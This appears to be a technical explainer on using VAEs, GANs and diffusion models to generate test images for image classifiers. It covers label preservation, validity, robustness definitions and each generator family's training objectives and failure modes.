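# VAEs, GANs and diffusion models as sources of test images for image classifiers

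## What a generated test image has to do

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or the 1,000 object categories in ImageNet. Developers train it on images that people have labelled, then need to find out where it goes wrong. One approach, which software-testing researchers have pursued mainly since 2020, is to make new images with a generative model. This model, called the generator, turns a list of numbers, called the latent vector, into an image. The tester adjusts the numbers to change the image until the classifier gives a wrong answer.

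Most of this work uses three families of generator. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress images into latent vectors and to rebuild images from them. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks in competition, one to make images and the other to tell them from real ones. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image remains. The families differ in realism (how closely the images resemble those the classifier will receive in use), diversity (how much of the possible variety they cover), control (how predictably a tester can steer the image) and training stability (how reliably training produces a usable generator). A generator can do well on all four and still be of little use, because a misclassified image does not always reveal a fault in the classifier.

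### Scores, test sets and the missing label

The last layer of a typical classifier is a softmax function, which converts the network's raw outputs into one score per class. Each score lies between 0 and 1, the scores sum to 1, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. A sloppy 4 might get 0.55 for "4" and 0.40 for "9", with the remaining 0.05 shared among the other eight digits. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, call these scores a surrogate for confidence, which is more cautious than treating them as probabilities of being right. The scores are useful in testing because they can change before the predicted class does. As the score for "4" falls towards the score for "9", the image approaches the decision boundary, where the two classes tie for the top score, and a search can use the shrinking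 gap as a guide.

Developers usually check a classifier on a held-out test set, a part of the labelled collection that they keep out of training. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) defines correctness as the probability that the model's output matches the true label on future, unknown data, and treats the test set as a simulation of that data. But a held-out set measures accuracy only on data from exactly the same source as the training data, as Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) note in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*. Their example is a classifier that separates castles from palaces by whether the sky is cloudy. If most castles in the collection have cloudy skies, so will most castles in the held-out part, and the classifier will score well there. More varied photographs would help, but images of real objects and scenes are expensive to collect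 and hard to sample at random, as *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (2024) points out.

A generator solves the shortage of images but not the shortage of labels. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is whatever supplies the right answer for a given input. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) applies the term to cases where verifying a test's result is extremely difficult or impossible. Dunn and colleagues write O(x) for the true class of an image x and f(x) for the classifier's answer. A test fails when f(x) ≠ O(x). But nobody has a program that computes O; if they did, they would have no reason to train f. Asking people to label every generated image brings back much of the expense the generator was meant to save.

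A generated image has no label of its own, so most test generators assume one. They start with a seed, which is a latent vector with an intended class or, in older methods, a labelled image. They change the seed slightly and assume that its class stays the same. With a conditional generator, which also receives the class or description to depict, the label comes from the request, so a tester who asks for a 5 treats the result as a 5. Testers can also do without a label by running two classifiers on the same image and recording any disagreement. If the classifiers disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, provided that the image shows one of the classes.

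### Three outcomes that look alike to the program

Suppose the seed is a 9, and the search stops when a digit classifier labels the image a 4. The testing program records a failure, meaning that the classifier's label differs from the intended class. Three quite different kinds of image could lead to that record, and Maryam and colleagues illustrate each with a handwritten digit.

If the image still looks like a 9 to a human reader, the classifier has made a mistake. If it has become a clear 4, the classifier is right and the borrowed label is wrong. If it is a scribble that is no digit at all, there is no right answer, so the result doesn't count against the classifier. Ordinary software can reject such invalid input. Riccio and Tonella (2022) observe in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that a square-root function can raise an error when given a negative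 number, whereas an animal classifier given a picture of a car will still return the name of an animal.

People must judge whether a generated test image is valid and whether it is label-preserving. Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if human experts can recognise it and confidently give it a label from the classifier's domain. An image is label-preserving if it still shows the intended class. If the classifier mislabels an image that meets both conditions, the failure is confirmed (Riccio and Tonella call this a "true misclassification"). Validity is a weaker requirement than realism, because a digitally altered dog can look extremely unnatural and still be recognisable as an animal.

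The gap between recorded and confirmed failures can be large. In one experiment by Maryam and colleagues, a search through the latent space of a VAE changed the classifier's answer for all 99 usable seeds from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale handwritten digits. Two people then judged each image and agreed that 73 were digits and that 36 still showed the seed's digit, so there were almost three times as many recorded failures as confirmed ones.

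Automatic measures of test quality do not necessarily catch invalid images. Coverage metrics, for instance, measure how much of a network's internal activity a set of tests exercises. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) found that existing coverage metrics could not distinguish valid from invalid tests, so a tester who tries to raise coverage risks filling the test set with meaningless images.

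### From pixels to latent vectors

Early test generators for image classifiers changed the pixels of existing images. DeepXplore brightens an image or covers parts of it with small patches; DLFuzz adds noise. Many pixel-based methods limit the change, for example by letting no pixel change by more than ε, on the assumption that the original image's label will then still be correct. This assumption often holds. When Riccio and Tonella had people judge DLFuzz's output, 99% of the valid MNIST images had kept their label, but only 50% of the valid images from SVHN, which contains house numbers cropped from street photographs, had done so.

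Dunn and colleagues argue that a test image within ε of a labelled example can expose only one type of fault, a violation of the rule that changes smaller than ε should make no difference. No imperceptible change will turn a clear sky cloudy, so such an image cannot expose the fault in the castle classifier. They deliberately built classifiers with faults of this kind, and found that their own GAN-based tests could detect them but existing methods could not. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, doubt that a developer learns much from an odd pattern of pixels that is unlikely to occur in practice, since it is unclear how to fix the fault or whether it matters.

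Some testers moved to hand-built models of the input. DeepJanus converts a digit into a vector drawing, shifts the control points of its strokes, and renders the drawing back into pixels. This allows larger changes of shape, but someone has to design the model, and it may not work for other images. Riccio and Tonella reused the MNIST drawing model for SVHN and obtained black-and-white contours, although the originals were colour photographs. People accepted 61% of them as valid, and only 9% of the valid ones kept their label. Riccio and Tonella found no effective model for ImageNet, and they left DeepJanus out of that part of their study.

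A generator learns its description of the domain from data. This helps because very few possible pictures are meaningful. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and almost every way of setting them looks like static. The latent vector from which a generator makes an image is usually shorter (400 numbers for the MNIST VAE of Maryam and colleagues, 100 for their GAN). More importantly, the generator is trained to turn vectors in the usual range into images like those in its training data. Changing the vector can alter pose, style or colour all at once.

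Kang and colleagues compared searching over an image's pixels with searching over the latent vector of a VAE. For a digit classifier, they chose a target value of surprise adequacy, a score for how unusual the network's internal activity is compared with its activity on the training images. Both searches started from random values and went through them one at a time, adding a random number to each and keeping the change if it brought the score closer to the target. The two searches reached similar scores, but the pixel search produced an image with no overall structure, while the latent search produced something that looks like a digit.

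The researchers compared an illustrative pair of images by eye, and they targeted surprise rather than a wrong answer. This evidence supports only a claim about validity. Later measurements by Riccio and Tonella support that claim but also show its limits. They ran SINVAD, the tool that came out of this work, on seeds of the digit 5. On MNIST, every image on which their two judges agreed was a valid digit, but only 58% of the valid ones were still a 5. On SVHN, 90% were valid and only 9% had kept their label. The tool would have scored well on both datasets in an evaluation that checked only validity.

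GAN-based tests can also lose their intended class. Dunn and colleagues cite earlier experiments with human participants in which about 80% of their tests kept it. For the same technique, Riccio and Tonella measured 54% on MNIST, 46% on SVHN and 100% on a set of 20 ImageNet pizza images. These uneven rates suggest that label preservation depends on the dataset and the search settings at least as much as on the tool, and that testers should measure it each time.

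### Two meanings of "robustness"

Researchers use "robustness" for two properties. One is stability, meaning that the classifier's answer stays the same when someone makes a small change to an existing image. The other is correct behaviour on new, realistic images. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) reserves "robustness testing" for changes that preserve an image's meaning and calls the search for novel valid images "generalization testing". *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) and *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) call the latter "functional testing". *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024), however, presents a robustness benchmark that measures accuracy on new pictures from diffusion models, with varied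 backgrounds, textures and materials, and reports that accuracy fell by up to 60%.

A stability test compares the classifier's outputs before and after a change, f(x) and f(x′), so it needs no true label. A correctness test compares f(x′) with the true label, O(x′). A classifier that labels a 4 as "9", and does the same for an altered copy that is still a 4, is stable but wrong. If the change turns a 9 into a 4, a classifier whose output changes from "9" to "4" is unstable but correct. The two tests give the same result when the classifier was right about the seed and the new image has kept its class, which is one more reason to check label preservation.

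The distinction affects how to read published totals. In *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) report nearly 3,000 failures for each of two MNIST classifiers. In that experiment they count any answer that differs from the answer on the seed, though they acknowledge that such changes are not definitive semantic errors. They also use a separate vision network to measure how far each image has moved from its seed, but no people check the labels. Their totals measure instability, so they are not comparable with the 36 confirmed failures of Maryam and colleagues.

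*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) falls between the two meanings. It starts with a requirement in ordinary language, such as that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, and with real images on which the system complies. A diffusion model then changes something irrelevant to the requirement, such as the colour of the vehicle in front, and the researchers test whether the system still complies. As in a stability test, the starting image already exists, but the change can be large and the researchers judge the system by a stated rule for correct behaviour.

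| Study | Generator | What the study counts | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | VAE | Answer differs from the answer on the starting image | Aimed at new realistic images |
| *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* | VAE, to keep tests valid | Goals of existing pixel-changing tools | Stability |
| Dunn and colleagues | GAN | Answer differs from the requested class | New realistic images |
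| Riccio and Tonella | VAE and GAN, beside older methods | Failures that people judge for validity and label | Stability for pixel tools, new images for the others |
| Maryam and colleagues | VAE, GAN and diffusion | Failures that people judge for validity and label | New realistic images |
| Weißl and colleagues | GAN | Images where the top classes nearly tie | New images near the decision boundary |
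| Merabishvili and colleagues | GAN | Changed answers on images that people accept | New images near the decision boundary |
| Zhang and colleagues | Diffusion | Wrong answers on generated objects | New realistic images |
| Weissl and colleagues | Diffusion | Answer differs from the true label | New realistic images |
| Duan and colleagues | VAE with discrete codes | Answer differs from the answer on the seed, or two classifiers disagree | Stability, or agreement between classifiers |
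| Mozumder and colleagues | Diffusion | Requirement broken after an irrelevant change | Between the two |

The studies could be sorted differently. Weißl and colleagues class SINVAD as a functional test generator because it creates new inputs, while Duan and colleagues cite it as a precedent for counting changed answers. Both descriptions are accurate, because the first concerns the images SINVAD makes and the second concerns the rule it uses to record a failure.

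## How each model produces an image from a latent vector

VAEs, GANs and diffusion models have different training goals, and each goal leads to a typical fault: blurred images in VAEs, missing variety in GANs and slow generation in diffusion models. A toy dataset helps show why. Suppose that an "image" is a single number, and that the training data contain only −1 and +1, equally often. A good generator would output each value half the time. A value such as 0 counts as an invalid image because nothing like it occurs in the data.

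### VAEs: rebuilding an image from a description

A VAE compresses images with one network, the encoder, and rebuilds them with another, the decoder. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, train the two together by maximising the following quantity for each training image x:

L(x) = E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here z is the latent vector. For each image x, the encoder gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each entry of z, rather than a single z, and q(z | x) is the normal distribution with those values. E stands for the average over vectors drawn from that distribution. The decoder's output defines p(x | z), the probability density of the original image given z, so the first term, called the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder rebuilds the image well.

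The second term compares q(z | x) with the prior p(z), a standard normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every entry. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. For one entry of the latent vector it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), where log is the natural logarithm. Subtracting the divergence keeps the encoder's vectors in roughly the region that random draws from the prior would cover. Without this term, the encoder could scatter the training images over distant points, and a vector between those points might decode to nonsense.

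During training, the VAE computes z as μ + σn, where n is standard normal noise. Because all the randomness is in n, the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in μ or σ would affect the result. To make a new image after training, a tester either draws z from the prior or encodes an existing image and alters its vector, then runs the decoder once.

The blur comes from the reconstruction term. VAEs for images commonly use squared error, which amounts to assuming that x is normally distributed around the decoder's output with some fixed variance v. In the two-value example, suppose that z carries no information about whether x was −1 or +1. The decoder then has to give the same answer c in both cases, and its average squared error is

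½(1 − c)² + ½(−1 − c)² = 1 + c²

The best choice is c = 0, a value that never occurs in the data. Always outputting +1, which is a valid image, would double the average error to 2.

An informative z would remove the problem, but the KL term penalizes information in z. A latent vector that fully separates the two values adds at least log 2, or about 0.69, to the loss on average. It also removes the squared error of 1, which lowers the loss by 1/(2v). With v = 0.1 this reduction is 5, so separating the values lowers the total loss. With v = 1 the reduction is only 0.5, so the decoder that always outputs 0 has the lower loss.

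The latent vector z keeps only some of the detail in a real image. If an edge could lie in either of two places and z does not determine which, the decoder minimises squared error by drawing a grey band across both. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) attribute this blur to relying only on pixel-by-pixel errors, and they avoid it in their own autoencoder by adding other training losses. The blur is therefore a consequence of the usual VAE objective, and an encoder and decoder trained with a different loss may blur less.

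### GANs: passing for real

A GAN has no reconstruction term, because its generator network never receives an image to rebuild. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set up a game between a generator network G and a discriminator network D:

min over G, max over D, of V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real images x from the training data, and the second is over latent vectors z drawn from a fixed distribution, such as a standard normal. G(z) is the generated image. D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is real, so D is trained to raise V by giving high values to real images and low values to generated ones. G is trained to lower V by raising D's values for generated images. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes this as a zero-sum game, in which one network's gain is the other's loss.

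Goodfellow and colleagues trained the two networks alternately, updating the discriminator once and then the generator once. They also recommend training G to maximise log D(G(z)), because the original formula gives a poor generator very small gradients at the start of training. Once training ends, the tester discards the discriminator, draws a z and runs G on it once to produce an image.

For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

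D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

where p_data(x) is how often x occurs in the real data and p_g(x) is how often the generator produces it. In the two-value example, a generator that outputs 0 gets D*(0) = 0, because 0 never occurs among the real values. The average that minimised the VAE's squared error is therefore the worst possible answer here, which helps to explain why GAN images tend to be sharper.

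If the generator collapses and outputs only +1, that value makes up half of the real data and all of the generated data, so D*(+1) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = ⅓, while D*(−1) = 1. The formula then gives V ≈ −0.95. A generator that produced both values equally often would reach −log 4, or about −1.39, the lowest value possible against an optimal discriminator. The objective therefore penalises collapse as long as the discriminator is always optimal. Under that condition, as *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains, training the generator amounts to minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the real and generated distributions with an even mixture of the two and is zero only when they match.

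Actual training does not meet the condition. During the generator's turn, the discriminator is fixed and imperfect. If it gives +1 a value of 0.6 and −1 a value of 0.4, the generator does best by producing +1 every time. Nothing in its update pushes it to produce any −1s, because the first term of V, the only one with real images in it, does not depend on G. The discriminator can then learn to give +1 a lower value, and the generator may switch to producing −1 every time. Goodfellow and colleagues warned in the original paper that if G trains for too long without an update to D, it can map too many values of z to the same image. They called this "the Helvetica scenario", and most researchers now call it mode collapse. Their proof that the game reaches the right answer assumes that each player can adjust its output for every input directly, whereas real training changes the weights of a network.

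A collapsed generator is hard for a tester to notice because each image looks fine on its own. If the training data contains +1 and −1 but the generator produces only +1, every output is valid, and a classifier that handles +1 correctly but fails on −1 would pass every test. In practice, collapse is usually only partial. For example, a GAN trained on photographs of cars might produce cars of every colour but hardly any seen from behind.

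### Diffusion models: removing noise in steps

Diffusion models go back to squared error, the loss that blurred the VAE's output, but apply it to an easier question. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, take a training image x₀, choose a step number t at random between 1 and T, and mix the image with noise:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · n

Here n is a picture of standard normal noise with the same shape as the image. The number a_t follows a fixed schedule, from almost 1 at the first step, where the image is nearly clean, to almost 0 at step T, where hardly anything but noise is left. A network n_θ, whose weights are θ, receives the noisy image and the step number and has to predict the noise. Training minimises

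E‖n − n_θ(x_t, t)‖²

which is the squared difference between the true and predicted noise, averaged over training images, steps and noise. The right answer is always known because the training program added the noise itself. As *Generative Models* (2026) points out, the network predicts all the noise that separates x_t from the clean image, and not just the amount added at step t.

A diffusion model starts from pure noise, x_T. It predicts the noise, removes a small part of it, adds a little new random noise, and repeats this for T steps. Ho and colleagues used T = 1,000.

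Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean image, because x_t is known and subtracting one part leaves the other. The example is easier to follow in the second form, with the scaling factors left out. Let x = x₀ + sn, where x₀ is −1 or +1 and s is the standard deviation of the added noise. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, derive the denoiser with the smallest squared error for any finite training set. It outputs an average of the training images, weighting each one by how likely it is to have produced the noisy input. With only −1 and +1 in the data, the weights are proportional to exp(−(x + 1)²/2s²) and exp(−(x − 1)²/2s²), and the average simplifies to

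D(x; s) = tanh(x/s²)

where D now stands for the denoiser, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1. For x = 0.5 and s = 2, the denoiser outputs about 0.12. So much noise could easily have pushed either value to 0.5, and the best estimate stays close to the overall average of 0. For the same x and s = 0.5, it outputs about 0.96, because +1 is now a far more likely origin than −1.

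Using the denoiser once, at high noise, would therefore produce an in-between value much like the blurred output of the VAE. The remedy is to move only part of the way towards the estimate and ask again at a lower noise level. One simple rule, a version of the method that Karras and colleagues analyse, keeps the estimate and shrinks the difference between x and the estimate in proportion to the drop in s. Starting from x = 0.5 at s = 2 and halving the noise three times before removing it altogether gives this sequence:

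| Noise level s | Current value x | Denoiser's output | Next value of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The process will now end at +1. By symmetry, a start at −0.5 would end at −1, so the generator can produce both values rather than a blur of the two or only one of them. Training also doesn't reward dropping one of the values. When the noise is strong, a denoiser that always output +1 would have an average squared error of about 2, compared with about 1 for one that always output 0. Rombach and colleagues similarly say that diffusion models do not show the mode collapse and training instabilities of GANs.

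This gradual commitment makes sampling slow. With the same four steps, a start at x = 0.01 ends at about 0.24, which is neither value; one further halving of the noise, to 0.125, brings it to 1.00. The steps cannot run in parallel because each needs the result of the one before, and each requires a full run of a large network. Rombach and colleagues cite a model that needed about five days on one high-end graphics processor to produce 50,000 images, about nine seconds per image. Better stepping rules reduce the number of runs considerably, to 35 per image in the work of Karras and colleagues.

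The formula for the ideal denoiser only averages training images, so a network that matched it exactly would end each run at a copy of one. That is the right result when the data are −1 and +1, but it would be useless to a tester who wants new images. A trained network produces new images by departing from the formula, because it has to fit a vast number of noisy inputs with one set of weights and applies what it has learned from one image to another. The objective alone does not guarantee that these departures produce realistic images.

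### What the tester gets to change

The latent vector has a different origin and a very different size in each family of models. The generators that Maryam and colleagues compared illustrate these differences. Their datasets included CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and their diffusion model was Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public model that makes images from text descriptions.

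| Generator | Numbers in the latent vector | Route from a real image to a latent vector |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 400 (MNIST), 800 (SVHN), 1,024 (CIFAR-10), 512 (ImageNet) | The encoder supplies one |
| GAN | 100 (MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10), 128 (ImageNet) | None by default |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16,384 (all four) | Possible by running the denoising process backwards |

The VAE's encoder lets a tester start with a real, labelled image and look for failures close to it. A GAN maps only from latent vector to image. Developers can train an extra network to find a latent vector for a given photograph, but it may recover the photograph only approximately. A diffusion model also normally starts from random noise. In the version that Karras and colleagues study, the starting noise is the only source of randomness, and the equation that turns noise into an image also works in reverse. Ho and colleagues'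 procedure adds fresh noise at each step, so a tester must reuse that noise as well as the starting vector to get the same image.

The 16,384 numbers form a 4 × 64 × 64 grid, with four values at each of 64 × 64 positions. This is more than 20 times the number of pixels in an MNIST image. A diffusion model removes noise without changing the grid's shape, so its starting noise has to be the same size as its output. The short vectors of the VAE and the GAN describe the whole image, and no entry corresponds to a particular place in it. The diffusion model's noise has a spatial layout, so a tester who changes it at random changes thousands of local values, most of which have no obvious meaning.

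In the standard forms of all three families, a small enough change in the latent vector makes only a small change in the image, at least when any additional noise stays fixed. In the example, a generator that outputs −1 for some latent vectors and +1 for others must therefore output 0 somewhere on any path between them. The diffusion process does so when it starts at exactly x = 0, where the denoiser's output is 0 at every noise level. Better training can narrow the region of latent vectors that produce in-between values, but cannot remove it. A tester looking for the decision boundary between two classes will spend much of the search in that region, which is also where an image is most likely to no longer match its label or to stop looking like anything recognizable.

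### Latent diffusion: a diffusion model with a decoder

The grid in Stable Diffusion is smaller than the picture it produces because the model works on compressed codes instead of pixels. This design, called a latent diffusion model, was introduced by Rombach and colleagues to reduce computation. Developers first train an autoencoder, an encoder and a decoder that compress and rebuild images. They then encode the training images and train a diffusion model on the codes, using the same noise-prediction loss with the code in place of x₀. To generate an image, the model denoises a random grid into a code, and the decoder turns the code into pixels in a single pass. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, each side of the grid is one eighth as long as that side of the picture. A 512 × 512 picture with three colour values per pixel is represented by 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer than the picture itself contains.

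To make the output depend on a text description y, a second network τ turns the description into numbers. The denoising network receives these numbers at each step along with the noisy code c_t, and its loss becomes E‖n − n_θ(c_t, t, τ(y))‖². Conditional VAEs and GANs receive a class label in much the same way.

In a latent diffusion model, "latent" can refer to either the random grid at the start or the finished code that goes to the decoder. Both have the same shape, but the encoder produces only the finished code. Here "latent vector" means the starting grid, because that is what Maryam and colleagues changed.

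Latent diffusion also uses techniques from VAEs and GANs. Rombach and colleagues' autoencoder has, in one version, a slight KL penalty towards a standard normal distribution, as in a VAE. Its training also includes a discriminator, as in a GAN, and a perceptual loss, which compares images by features that another network extracts instead of by pixels. Stable Diffusion therefore produces its images with a VAE-like decoder trained partly as a GAN. When a study finds that "diffusion" gives more realistic tests than "VAEs", this better decoder may account for some of the difference, but comparing the complete models cannot show how much.

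The decoder also limits which images can be generated. *Boosting Latent Diffusion with Perceptual Objectives* (2024) traces a loss of detail in generated images to the separate training of the diffusion model and the decoder. The diffusion model learns to match codes without feedback on how the decoder turns them into images. Adding a loss based on the decoder's internal features improved FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, by 6% to 20%. Every test image goes through the same decoder, so if the decoder cannot produce a fine texture, no search over the starting noise will produce a test image with that texture.

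### VQ-VAE: a latent made of codewords

Some testing tools use variants of the basic models that offer a different kind of control. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced one such variant, the vector-quantised VAE, or VQ-VAE. It replaces the continuous latent vector with entries from a learned codebook of K vectors, e₁ to e_K. The encoder produces a grid of vectors, and the model replaces each one with the nearest codebook entry before decoding. For 128 × 128 colour images from ImageNet, the model used a 32 × 32 grid and a codebook of 512 entries, which takes about 43 times fewer bits than the pixels. The rebuilt images were only slightly blurrier than the originals.

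Training minimises a loss with three parts:

−log p(x | z_q) + ‖sg[z_e] − e‖² + β‖z_e − sg[e]‖²

Here z_e is the encoder's output, e is the nearest codebook entry, and z_q, the decoder's input, is equal to e. The first term is the reconstruction loss. The symbol sg means "stop gradient", so training treats whatever is inside the brackets as fixed. The second term therefore moves the codebook entry towards the encoder's output, and the third moves the encoder's output towards the entry. The weight β was 0.25, and results hardly varied for values between 0.1 and 2. The loss has no KL term to adjust, because under a uniform prior over the codebook the divergence is always log K.

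The running example has two codebook entries, −1 and +1, and the model replaces every latent value with one of them. Values of 0.3 and 0.1 both become +1, so the output changes only when the value drops below 0, and then it changes abruptly. Duan and colleagues rely on this replacement step to keep altered images plausible, but it offers less protection for a whole picture. The model makes the replacement separately at each of the 1,024 positions, so a grid of legitimate entries can still be an arrangement that no real image would produce. Van den Oord and colleagues had to train a second network on typical arrangements before they could generate new images from scratch. A tester can reduce this risk, but not remove it, by starting from the encoding of a real image and changing it only a little.

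### StyleGAN: a latent with layers

StyleGAN, introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018), keeps the GAN objective but changes how the latent vector z enters the generator. In an ordinary GAN, z goes in at the first layer. StyleGAN first passes z, a vector of 512 numbers, through an eight-layer mapping network to produce another vector of 512 numbers, w. A second network starts from a learned constant and builds the image in 18 layers, from 4 × 4 pixels up to 1,024 × 1,024. Each layer normalises every feature map (a grid showing where the network has detected some feature) to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then rescales and shifts it by amounts calculated from w. These amounts are the layer's "style". Because the next layer normalises again, each style mainly affects one scale.

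Combining the styles of two generated faces shows what each group of layers controls. When the coarse layers, up to 8 × 8 pixels, used the second face's styles, the result took on that face's pose, face shape and glasses. The middle layers, at 16 × 16 and 32 × 32, brought over smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, and the remaining layers brought over mainly the colour scheme and fine texture. Separate noise inputs control details such as the exact position of individual hairs, so a tester has to hold them fixed for w to determine the image completely.

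The mapping network is used because z has to follow a fixed distribution. Suppose the training photographs include men and women, and long and short hair, but no long-haired men. Random draws of z must almost never produce the missing combination, so the generator has to warp the space to leave it out. Moving in a straight line through z to lengthen someone's hair may then change other features too. The distribution of w isn't fixed in advance, so the mapping network can undo much of the warping. On two measures that the researchers devised for this purpose, w separated features better than a traditional generator's latent space.

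Weißl and colleagues use a later version, StyleGAN2, for boundary testing. They describe ordinary GANs and VAEs as having only one such layer. In StyleGAN2, they say, the first three layers of w control overall shape and perspective, the next four control textures and finer structure, and the last ones control little more than colour. How safe it is to change a layer depends on the classes. Changing the colours will rarely turn a car into a truck, but changing the shape easily can, and a 4 differs from a 9 only in shape.

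## Training stability, data and cost of each generator

Controlling images through a latent vector depends on a properly trained generator. VAEs, GANs and diffusion models tend to fail in different ways, and a few good-looking samples are often not enough to reveal the problem.

### VAEs: unused latent vectors and blurred images

Training a VAE rarely breaks down, because a single loss trains both the encoder and the decoder. The usual problem is that training settles on a poor solution. In the two-value example with v = 1, the loss was lowest when z carried no information and the decoder always output 0. In this failure, called posterior collapse, the encoder returns a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every image, the KL term falls to zero, and the decoder receives only noise. Often only some entries of the latent vector collapse.

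A tester can find the collapsed entries by averaging ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²) over a few thousand images for each entry. An average close to zero means that the entry carries almost no information about the image, so changing it during a search has little effect. Developers usually counter collapse by giving the KL term a smaller weight, or by starting the weight at zero and raising it gradually so that the decoder comes to depend on z before the penalty takes full effect. Too small a weight, however, brings back the scattered latent vectors that the KL term is meant to prevent. This affects testers who start from encoded images less than those who draw vectors at random. In a VQ-VAE, the KL divergence is constant, so it does not penalize information in the latent code.

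Over-smoothing is easier to see, and it can severely affect a test. Maryam and colleagues encoded 100 real test images for each task and counted how many of the rebuilt images the classifier still labelled correctly. The counts were 99 for MNIST, 66 for SVHN, 39 for CIFAR-10, 25 for ImageNet pizzas and 14 for ImageNet teddy bears. The classifiers' own errors explain part of this loss but probably not most of it, since their reported accuracies were 95% on SVHN, 86% on CIFAR-10 and 75% on ImageNet. The ImageNet VAE described each picture with 512 numbers, while the classifier takes 150,528 as input.

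Testers can run the same check before any search by comparing the classifier's accuracy on held-out images with its accuracy on the rebuilt versions. If accuracy drops a lot, a longer latent vector may help. The perceptual loss and discriminator that Rombach and colleagues added to their autoencoder may also help, although a discriminator introduces some of a GAN's instability.

### GANs: circling, runaway gradients and missing variety

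A GAN has no single loss that falls as the images improve. A very small example shows what can happen instead. Suppose that every real image is the number 0, that the generator always outputs one adjustable number θ, and that the discriminator gives an image x the score ψx. The discriminator tries to score real images above generated ones, and the generator tries to raise its own score. In the simplest version of the game, with step size h, the updates are

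θ ← θ + hψ and ψ ← ψ − hθ

The right answer is θ = 0 and ψ = 0, but the updates circle around it. If both networks update at the same moment with h = 0.1, starting from θ = 1 and ψ = 0, their distance from the answer grows by a factor of 1.64 in 100 steps. If the networks take turns updating, they still circle the answer, but the distance doesn't keep growing. In a real GAN, this circling makes image quality repeatedly improve and worsen.

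Gradient penalties damp the circling. They add the squared slope of the discriminator's score to its loss, where D(x) is now the raw score rather than a probability:

R₁ = (γ/2) · E‖∇D(x)‖², averaged over real images

R₂ is the same quantity averaged over generated images. In the small example the slope is ψ, so R₁ subtracts a further hγψ in the second update. With γ = 1, the distance from the answer after 100 steps is less than 1% of its starting value. The slope matters in real networks for the same reason. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, point out that once the generator matches the data, any remaining slope in the discriminator pushes the generator away again. They add that an older penalty, which aims for a slope of 1 instead of 0, therefore fails to make training converge.

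The discriminator can also become too accurate early in training, when generated images are still easy to tell from real ones. Maximising log D(G(z)), as Goodfellow and colleagues recommended, keeps the generator's gradient from vanishing at that stage, but the gradient can then become far too large. Whenever training diverged in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, the discriminator's gradient on generated images had exploded. R₁ alone could not prevent this because it penalises the discriminator's gradient only on real images, which look nothing like the images generated early in training. R₂ applies the same penalty on generated images.

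Mode collapse needs a different remedy, the relativistic loss, which compares real and generated images in pairs. An ordinary discriminator compares every image with the same threshold, so a generator can reach a low loss by moving all its output just past that threshold in one place. With the relativistic loss, the discriminator minimises the average of log(1 + exp(D(G(z)) − D(x))), where x is a real image, and the generator maximises it, as before. In the two-value example, if the generator outputs only +1, its images are also compared with real −1s, and it is penalised in those pairs for as long as the discriminator gives −1 the higher score.

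Huang and colleagues tested the two remedies separately on StackedMNIST, a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image. They trained a small GAN with each loss and used an MNIST classifier to count how many kinds each GAN produced.

| Loss | With R₁ only | With R₁ and R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Training diverged | 693 of 1,000 kinds |
| Relativistic | Training diverged | All 1,000 kinds |

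The R₁ and R₂ penalties made training stable, and the relativistic loss, which compares real and generated images in pairs, restored the missing variety. Without R₂, training with the relativistic loss still failed, even when γ, the weight on R₁, was varied over a thousandfold range.

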